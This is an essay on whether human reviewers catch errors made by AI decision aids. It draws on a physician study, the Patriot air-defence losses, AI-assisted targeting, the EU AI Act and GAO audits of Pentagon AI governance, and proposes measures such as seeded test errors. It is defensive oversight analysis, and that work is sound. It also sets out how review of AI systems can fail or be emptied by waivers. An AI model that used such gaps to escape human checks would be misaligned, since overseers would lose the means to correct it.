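In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians in dermatology 16 exam-style questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw the answer and sources of an AI assistant called CORA, judged whether the sources supported the answer, and gave their own final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

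The published counts also show that the physicians were more accurate with CORA than without it, but less accurate than CORA alone. CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions (12.5%), while the physicians' final answers were wrong in 128 (17.4%). They caught 31 of CORA's 92 errors (d = 34%), but gave a wrong final answer in 67 of the 644 cases where CORA was right (f = 10%). To do better than CORA alone with the same rate of false overrides, they would have needed to catch about 73% of its errors.

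Results on exam questions may not carry over to a clinic, where the doctor may notice things that nobody typed into the software. But other trials point in a similar direction. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a second trial, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on patient care but took longer. In a third, from 2026, doctors did better with an AI than with conventional resources but did not clearly beat the AI working alone.

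Sources made the physicians trust CORA more, whether or not its answers were right. Among physicians who had first answered correctly and then saw a wrong answer from CORA, 23 of 25 kept their own answer when none of the sources seemed to support CORA's. When at least one source did, only 8 of 23 kept it. These numbers are small, and the errors that came with persuasive sources may have been more plausible to begin with. Still, requiring the system to cite its evidence could make reviewers worse at catching errors that the sources seem to support.

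Explanations may also fail to help reviewers catch errors. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and pictures showing the basis for the advice did not remove the effect. According to research cited in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than doing the task from scratch. An arrow pointing to the gun barrel on a supposed tank would therefore help an analyst, who can check it by looking at the image. A list of the factors behind a benefit score would not help much if the reviewer had to rebuild the claimant's tenancy history to check them.

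### The Patriot losses of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March 2003 one battery's system classified a British Tornado returning to Kuwait as a missile that homes in on radar. The battery's crew fired and killed both airmen. On 2 April another battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and killed the pilot.

People were present in both cases and could have withheld fire. The British board of inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats rather than on threats specific to Iraq or on spotting false alarms. The battery also lacked its full communications links, so the crew had little independent information against which to check the classification. Horowitz and Kahn describe the two losses as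 a cascade of human and machine failures, to which an organisational habit of defaulting to the automated settings contributed.

People can also cause deaths by distrusting a system that is correct. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 with 290 people on board. They say the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. Simply telling crews to doubt the system would lead to fewer accidents like the Patriot's but perhaps more like this one.

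### How much time reviewers had in Iran

A commentary in War on the Rocks puts the number of AI-assisted targets on the first day of the war with Iran at roughly 1,000, which would have given one reviewer 86 seconds for each target, or ten reviewers about 14 minutes. Kahn and colleagues, citing a Bloomberg report of March 2026, give a broadly consistent account, in which US Central Command reportedly used the Maven system extensively and commanders received in minutes information that used to take hours or days. They write that the United States attacked thousands of targets in a short period but give no first-day total, so the figure of 1,000 is best treated as an estimate.

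Later targeting rates could leave reviewers even less time. War on the Rocks reports a claim by the Maven project that it has since reached 5,000 targets in a day. At that rate, each of ten reviewers would have under three minutes per target. Intelligence officials have set a goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. Spending 14 minutes on each decision would take more than 230 people working at once.

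Very little is public about the actual review, and these averages don't describe it. The command has not said how many people checked the targets, what they saw, how many they rejected or how often they were right to do so. Planners may have vetted some of the targets months before the war, in which case 86 seconds could be enough to confirm that nothing had changed. Reviewers may have spent an hour on a building near a hospital and seconds on an isolated radar. Guessing is risky, because Kahn and colleagues say that in an earlier case, initial reports that Israeli operators had only seconds to check targets from a system called Lavender were probably wrong.

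More time doesn't guarantee better review. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes the research on time pressure and automation bias as inconclusive, with effects that seem to depend on the task. The effort needed to correct an error may matter as much as the time available. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels and were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra work. If an analyst can accept a system's flag with one click but has to fill in a form to reject it, she will catch fewer errors even when she has plenty of time.

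### Requirements for the reviewer

The British directive on military AI lets a project take credit for human review when it rates the remaining risk, so somebody should have to prove that the review works. For the vehicle aid, the contract and the ministry's own operating rules could include these terms:

| Requirement | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Seeded errors | Each month the test team shall add 60 known false flags to the analysts' ordinary work. |
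| Override rates | The ministry shall report the share of false flags that analysts reject and the share of true flags that they reject. |
| Review time | No analyst shall receive more than 240 flags in an eight-hour shift. |
| Independent evidence | The screen shall show an earlier image of the same place, and data from a second sensor where available. |
| Training on failures | Before starting work, each analyst shall review 50 recorded mistakes by the aid, mixed with correct flags. |

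Planting known errors directly measures the analysts' detection rate, d. Airport security software already does this by adding fake weapons to X-rays of real bags. If analysts reject 45 of 60 planted false flags, their detection rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 63% to 84%. A project that had assumed 95% would have to reassess its risk. The software must withdraw each planted flag as soon as the analyst has decided, so that it can't reach a commander. The planted errors should also resemble the aid's real ones, because analysts who reject obvious fakes may still accept a false flag on a lorry loaded with pipes.

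The overall override rate can't replace these measurements. In the example with 10,000 results, a perfect reviewer would overturn the 400 wrong ones. A reviewer who overturned 400 results at random would have the same override rate but catch only about 16 errors and create about 384 new ones. Green criticises guidance that treats frequent disagreement with an algorithm as a sign of meaningful oversight. To estimate f, the test team also needs to plant flags it knows are correct, or have a second group re-examine a sample of rejected flags.

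The limit of 240 flags gives an analyst two minutes for each, compared with 48 seconds in the lorry case. Limiting the workload is better than locking the "accept" button for two minutes, because a locked button only makes her wait. The ministry should find the right limit by testing analysts at several workloads and seeing where their detection rate drops.

Evidence is independent only if the aid did not choose or mark it, so CORA's sources would not qualify. A stronger version would have the analyst record her own judgement before she sees the aid's. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance. It doesn't eliminate the problem, since many of CORA's physicians gave up correct answers even though they had all answered first. Recording a judgement first also loses most of the time the aid was meant to save, so the ministry might reserve this step for flags that could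 lead to a strike.

Training on failures would have helped the Patriot crew, but Green notes that training can reduce automation bias without eliminating it. The ministry should therefore expect a better detection rate after training, but still check it. Green recommends testing human review before adoption, first in cheap experiments with ordinary people and then with the practitioners who will do the job, and monitoring it once it is in use.

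### The oversight article in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Article 26 requires organisations using such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Both articles should apply to the benefit model from December 2027.

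This requires much more than having a person present. But most of the list concerns what the reviewer is able to do, and the article doesn't set a detection rate or require evidence that she catches errors. A department could warn investigators about automation bias in a training video and claim to have made them aware of it. A strict regulator might answer that a reviewer who misses nearly everything isn't overseeing the system "effectively". Until regulators or courts settle that question, a buyer who wants measured evidence that reviewers catch errors has to require it in the contract.

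The Act requires a stronger check for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police, border and asylum uses. If each reviewer independently catches half of the false matches, together they catch 75%. The second check adds much less if the same lookalikes tend to fool both reviewers, so someone would have to measure its effect here too.

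### Removing review that adds nothing

If tests show that reviewers make the results worse, the department can improve the review or stop it. Green argues that keeping a useless review makes a flawed system look safe and shifts blame from the officials who adopted the system to the clerk who approved its output.

Green proposes setting the algorithm's role by how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is for decisions with those stakes. If little discretion is needed and the algorithm has passed rigorous and open tests, it can decide mostly or entirely alone. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is poor, people should decide without it. In the other two cases, people should decide by default and use the algorithm only where tests show that it helps them. Green would also ban some uses, such as police facial recognition, because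 he thinks they would be unjust even if both the system and its reviewers were accurate.

Reviewers can make results worse even when they have information that the system lacks. Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, models an organisation that can act on a prediction or pass the decision to an employee with extra information but different priorities. Passing the decision on helps only if the employee's information could lead to either decision and the organisation would agree with the employee's choice in each case.

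Suppose a benefits department wants to investigate any claim with at least a 22% chance of error, and the model estimates a 24% chance for one claim. The investigator dislikes wasted work and investigates only if he thinks the chance is above 50%. If a letter in the file would move his estimate to either 60% or 10%, he will make the same choice the department would, so it should let him decide. If the letter would move his estimate only to 40% or 15%, he won't investigate either way, although the department would want him to at 40%. In that case, the department would do better to follow the model and have the claim investigated. The example assumes that the department knows the investigator's threshold, which in practice it would have to learn from his past decisions.

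The case for removing human review is weaker when review does more than correct errors. A claimant may reasonably want a person to hear her, and somebody has to be able to explain a decision to take her money away. EU data protection law also restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects on people, however accurate the system is. A department could respect these concerns and still stop reviewing routine approvals, since a claimant loses nothing if no official reads her form before it is approved. Its staff could spend the time on refusals, appeals and a random sample of the approvals. It should keep the sample even if the error rate is only 1%, because a change in the rules could raise the rate. At 10%, reviewers who wrongly overturn 3% of correct decisions would again improve the results if they caught more than 27% of the errors.

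## Whether organisations meet their own requirements

A department can write good rules for its reviewers and then not follow them, never planting a test error or counting the flags per shift. Outsiders usually have to find this out, because officials seldom publish the failures of programmes they run. The most detailed public evidence on military AI comes from GAO, the US congressional auditor. In April 2026 it published a review of how federal agencies buy AI, and in October a review of the Pentagon's programme for responsible AI.

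### The Pentagon's responsible-AI programme

In 2022 the defence department published a plan to put its ethical principles and six tenets into practice. The plan has 64 lines of effort, which GAO says are meant to develop the tools, processes and resources that projects need at each stage of a system's life. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 (45%) were still incomplete, Military Times reported.

That count is a rough guide, because it gives every line of effort equal weight. One of the first the department completed was having its components (the armed services and defence agencies) designate or hire a responsible-AI lead, which is probably much easier than building a test tool. Completing a line of effort also doesn't show that any project has used the result.

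The division that runs the programme received authority for ten posts in 2023 and had filled three by February 2026. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. The department's components carry out most of the plan themselves, so the three staff aren't supposed to inspect every project. If they divided the department's 378 reported uses of AI between them, each person would have 126 to look after and less than two working days a year for each use. But the components still need somewhere to take their questions, and they didn't have that for most of a year.

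The Responsible AI Working Council, the department's forum for such questions since 2021, did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials said other work, including guidance on generative AI, had taken priority. Four components told GAO they had problems in that period that collaboration would have eased. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), the Joint Staff had trouble coordinating its work under the 2022 plan, and the Air Force struggled to learn from other components while it built its own governance structure. The council is meeting again, but it has no charter defining who does what or how often it must meet.

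The programme's definition of responsible AI has also changed. According to GAO, the January 2026 strategy "clarified" that responsible AI means using models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. An official could meet that requirement by switching suppliers, without testing anything. The older principles and tenets remain in place, so two officials could both claim to practise responsible AI while doing different things.

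### Ten projects out of 378

GAO also surveyed ten components and asked each about one AI project. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. Four officials said their projects' requirements weren't aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) says that in those four cases no requirements matched the tenets. That is a stronger claim, because a project with a monitoring requirement but no fairness requirement would be only partly unaligned.

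GAO's sample is too small to show that 40% of the Pentagon's AI projects ignore the tenets. Even if GAO had drawn the ten projects at random, the 95% confidence interval around four in ten would be about 12% to 74%, or 46 to 279 of the 378 uses. The sample wasn't random, so that interval doesn't strictly apply. Each component supplied one project, so a small agency counted as much as the Army.

The survey is more useful as a counterexample to the claim that the department's tenets reach every project. Respondents for four of the first ten projects an auditor asked about said the tenets had not reached them. Such projects are probably not rare, because if they made up only 5% of all projects, a random sample of ten would include four or more about once in 1,000 times.

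The answers came from people who helped build the systems and had some reason to make their projects look good, so the true number may be higher than four. Some answers could also err in the other direction, because an engineer might have written a strict reliability requirement without knowing that it corresponds to a tenet. Some projects were at an early stage, when "don't know" is a reasonable answer about monitoring. It is a bad answer shortly before deployment, but the published totals don't separate early projects from those close to deployment.

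Six of the ten officials said that their teams had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment. This is partly a good sign, because a team that looks for risks should find some, so an assessor might start with the other four officials' teams.

British evidence comes partly from the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork Responsible AI Senior Officers Report 2025* (2025), published by the senior officers whom JSP 936 makes responsible for assurance in each part of the ministry. These officers know their projects better than a visiting auditor does, but a bad result would embarrass them. The most informative figures in any such self-assessment are those that could have come out badly, such as the number of projects an officer stopped or sent back for more tests.

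### Thirteen purchases

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examines 13 AI purchases in detail, four of them military, along with 44 related contracts and agreements. Officials at all the agencies reported the same six difficulties: finding technical experts, protecting data and intellectual property, slow contracting, defining requirements, testing, and working out the price. The unanimity is less striking because GAO picked the issues that most agencies had raised and then confirmed them with the rest. GAO also says that the sample can't be generalised. The individual cases are more informative because they show how a missing requirement causes trouble later.

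Maven, the Pentagon's system for finding objects in aerial images, is the closest real counterpart to the vehicle aid. The Pentagon first funded it without well-defined requirements to get the technology quickly. Officials then found they couldn't hold suppliers to account for their weekly deliveries, because the contracts didn't define what those deliveries had to achieve. They are now adding performance measures before awarding the next contracts.

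The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bought a model that assesses storm damage from aerial photographs. It hadn't secured the data rights to share the model's results with state governments and other federal bodies, which also needed them for disaster recovery. FEMA staff found that the model struggled to distinguish types of home, and they expected it to do worse in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the supplier but kept no record of this. An official in another state who used the same contract would have had to rediscover the problem, probably after a disaster.

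Another FEMA model helped to draft local plans for reducing disaster risk. FEMA could not negotiate a new contract for it and still meet its deadlines, so it used an existing one. As a result, it could not require the supplier to test the model after the award. By February 2026 FEMA had retired both models. GAO doesn't say why, so these cases don't prove that weak contracts made the models fail.

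The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) uses AI to help assess benefit claims, much like the invented benefit model. Its officials struggled to set criteria for choosing a supplier because they had too few technical experts. They also found that the department's standard security wording didn't protect veterans' information well enough. Sometimes a buyer has no requirements to enforce. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, received a chatbot it hadn't asked for as an extra with its building maintenance software.

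In two cases officials did apply a standard and rejected the product. The first product was a VA model for finding signs of suicidal thinking in veterans' survey answers. The VA withdrew it before it entered service because it didn't improve enough on existing tools to justify the cost. But the VA didn't record what it had learned, although it was buying several other AI tools for suicide prevention. The second was targeting software proposed to the Army, which turned it down. It would have cost about $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet.

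None of the four agencies that ran these purchases had a policy requiring staff to collect such lessons. All four agreed to introduce one. Officials told GAO that they each had to work out on their own how to buy AI.

### Why requirements go unmet

Little happens to an official who ignores a tenet. The tenets come from a memorandum, and GAO can recommend changes but can't impose them. The Pentagon accepted both of GAO's October recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the division's staffing. In a review of how the chief AI officer's staff govern and buy AI, the Pentagon's inspector general (2024) distinguishes between agreeing to a recommendation and carrying it out. The review labels a recommendation "resolved" once managers have agreed to act or proposed a suitable remedy, and "closed" only after the inspectors have verified the result. At publication, one of its two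 recommendations to the chief AI officer was closed and the other was only resolved.

The department does sometimes complete the work GAO recommends. GAO closed a 2022 recommendation about the department's AI strategy after a more complete strategy appeared in November 2023. The department has had more difficulty with staffing. In December 2023 GAO found that it couldn't fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which jobs needed AI skills. Without this information, officials can't easily tell how many testers they lack. GAO has since asked Congress to consider ordering the department to assign responsibility for identifying its AI workforce and to set a timetable.

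Reorganisation makes it harder still to keep posts filled. The chief AI officer used to report to the deputy secretary, but since August 2025 has reported to the official in charge of research and engineering. Donald Bacon, a Republican congressman, complained in May 2025 that the department had "too little clarity in who is responsible for what". In autumn 2026 Soldier Systems Daily (2026) published an announcement of a "Super Intelligence Office" that supports Maven and continues existing programmes "under the new banner". This may be the old AI office renamed.

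Officials can also remove a requirement instead of meeting it. At the Pentagon, the Barrier Removal Board that Hegseth created in January 2026 can waive any requirement that isn't in statute. Such a board could do some good, because some rules are obsolete and a recorded waiver at least lets the risk owner know which protection is missing. For that, the record needs to include the system, the requirement, the reason, the person who accepted the risk and the date the waiver ends.

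Waivers can also make compliance figures meaningless. Suppose 40 of 100 projects have skipped a required test, and the board waives the test for all 40. Compliance rises from 60% to 100%, although no system has become safer.

Civil agencies can produce the same effect. The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21 gave them until April 2026 to apply its minimum practices to high-impact AI or stop using it. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system or reclassify a use as not high-impact. Suppose an agency starts with 50 high-impact uses. By the deadline it fully complies for 30, waives a practice for eight, reclassifies seven and retires five. It can truthfully report no breaches, even though 15 systems remain in use without all the minimum practices. A government-wide compliance rate would therefore mean little without separate totals for waived, reclassified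 and retired uses.

Civil agencies have to publish lists of their AI uses, though GAO found incomplete entries when it reviewed the lists in 2023. By June 2026 the budget office had disclosed more than 3,600 active or planned uses, according to Fortune (2026). The defence department is exempt from this requirement, so GAO had to work with officials to choose the four military purchases for its April review from a classified list of more than 200 AI activities. Outside researchers can't see that list, so they can't draw a random sample from it or calculate what share of the projects meets any requirement. Secrecy may be justified for a particular target-recognition system, but it is harder to see why the department couldn't publish totals.

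Congress could impose consequences because it controls the budget. In September 2026 three Democratic senators, Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons, wrote that they were increasingly worried agencies were putting rapid adoption ahead of effective governance. Their letter carries no penalty unless Congress follows it with a law or a budget cut.

### The case that slow assurance costs lives

Many officials who skip a requirement think that meeting it would do more harm than good. In a January speech, Hegseth said it was unacceptable that the department's staffing and committee cycles were "measured in months and years". Buyers outside the Pentagon also object to the delays. VA leaders told GAO that a conventional contract can take two years to award, by which time what they are buying is no longer innovative. If the contract is for a system that speeds up claims, veterans wait two years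 longer than necessary for the improvement.

Delay can do more harm in war. In February 2005 US Marine commanders in Iraq urgently requested 1,169 armoured vehicles designed to withstand roadside bombs. The Department of Defense didn't make these vehicles its top purchasing priority until May 2007, and bombs killed hundreds of American troops in the meantime. Spending those two years perfecting a test plan would not have been the cautious choice.

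An enemy also adapts during the delay. If the ministry takes a year to approve an aid that recognises this year's decoys, the other side may have replaced them by the time the aid enters service, and even a strong assurance case would then cover outdated conditions.

This is a strong argument against delay, but testing caused only part of the delay in these cases. VA officials blamed market research and contract approvals, and the Marines' request stalled because senior officials gave it too little priority. When the Pentagon finally hurried, it relied mostly on proven technology, ordered from several makers and tested the vehicles while factories were building more. Security certification is a better example for critics of assurance, because the checking itself takes much of the time.

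Speed didn't guarantee good value either. In 2012 the economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the new vehicles had saved no more lives than much cheaper ones with medium armour. If they are right, the troops needed better armour quickly, but comparing the two designs would still have been worthwhile.

### The case that untested systems fail in the field

The US Navy entered the Second World War having hardly ever tested its Mark 14 torpedo with live warheads, partly to save money. The torpedo ran about ten feet too deep. Its magnetic trigger often went off early or not at all, and its contact trigger tended to jam on a direct hit. Each fault hid the next, because as long as the torpedoes were passing under their targets, crews couldn't discover that the contact trigger jammed. The navy didn't fix all three faults until autumn 1943, almost two years into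 its war. A few dozen realistic tests in peacetime would probably have revealed them.

The submarine crews found the faults, as supporters of early fielding often say users will, but officials ashore spent months blaming the crews' aim. The same could easily happen with an AI aid, because a missed vehicle leaves no trace and a manager can always blame the analyst.

Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Military Times that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". On this view, users learn a system's limits from testing, and without that knowledge they either trust it too much or leave it switched off. The Pentagon's 2022 plan similarly claimed that responsible AI would overcome hesitancy and so speed up adoption.

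The claim about hesitancy looks doubtful, at least for office tools. By June 2026 about 1.5 million people in the department, or 43% of its staff, were using commercial AI tools, according to Fortune, although nearly half of the responsible-AI plan was unfinished. Staff evidently try chatbots without waiting for assurance. They may be more careful with software that ranks targets, and the number of users doesn't show how many rely on the tools for serious work. But if staff readily adopt untested tools, misplaced trust is probably a greater danger than hesitancy, and that is also a reason to test.

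Both sides can also cite Maven. The department got a working system years earlier than a conventional programme would have delivered it, and commanders have since used it in a war. But the system still performed well below human analysts in the Army's tests, and for years its managers lacked the contract terms to make suppliers do better.

### Evidence that would decide between them

The disagreement depends on a few quantities that somebody could measure. Suppose an aid that warns patrols of ambushes saves b lives a month if it works. There is a probability q that it has a serious flaw, in which case it costs h lives a month, because patrols take roads that it wrongly marks as clear. A test takes T months and always finds the flaw. Without the test, people in the field take D months to notice the flaw and withdraw the aid. Fielding the aid at once is better if:

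(1 − q)bT > qhD

The left side is the expected number of lives lost by waiting for the test, and the right side is the expected number lost by not testing. Take b = 2, h = 5 and q = 20%:

| Length of test | Time to notice a flaw in the field | Expected deaths from waiting | Expected deaths from fielding at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 months | 9.6 | 2 |
| 6 months | 20 months | 9.6 | 20 |
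| 1 month | 2 months | 1.6 | 2 |

The first row supports Hegseth and the second supports the testers. The rows differ only in how quickly people in the field notice a flaw. A department that wants to field systems early therefore needs better monitoring than one that fields them later. Three of the ten officials in GAO's survey didn't know whether their systems would have any monitoring. The third row shows the value of a faster test. Digital twins (virtual copies of a system) might speed up testing. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reports that GAO counts them among the leading practices that Pentagon policy doesn't fully follow.

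The model leaves out a lot. Real tests miss some flaws, and an enemy who discovers one first can make the losses much worse. A wrongful strike also can't be reversed by withdrawing the software. Still, it identifies the records that would help:

- For T, project diaries that separate the days spent on testing from those spent on contracting, security certification and waiting for a signature. If testing accounts for one month in 24, waiving it gains almost nothing.
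- For q and h, the share of systems in which testers find a serious fault, and an estimate of the harm that each fault would have done in service.
- For D, the time between a system's first serious error in use and the day somebody reported it.
- For b, a comparison between units that have the system and similar units that don't.

If the ministry can equip only ten of its 20 units this year, it could choose the ten by lot and compare the two groups' results, including how often users switch the system off. This need not delay anybody, since ten units would have to wait anyway. The ministry could also use the Barrier Removal Board's waivers to compare projects that skipped a test with projects that took it. That evidence would be weaker, because the board may grant waivers mainly to the safest projects or the most urgent ones.

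Neither side has much of this evidence yet. GAO concluded in April that it was too soon to tell which ways of buying AI work best in which circumstances. That won't change while agencies retire systems without recording what went wrong, as the VA and FEMA did.
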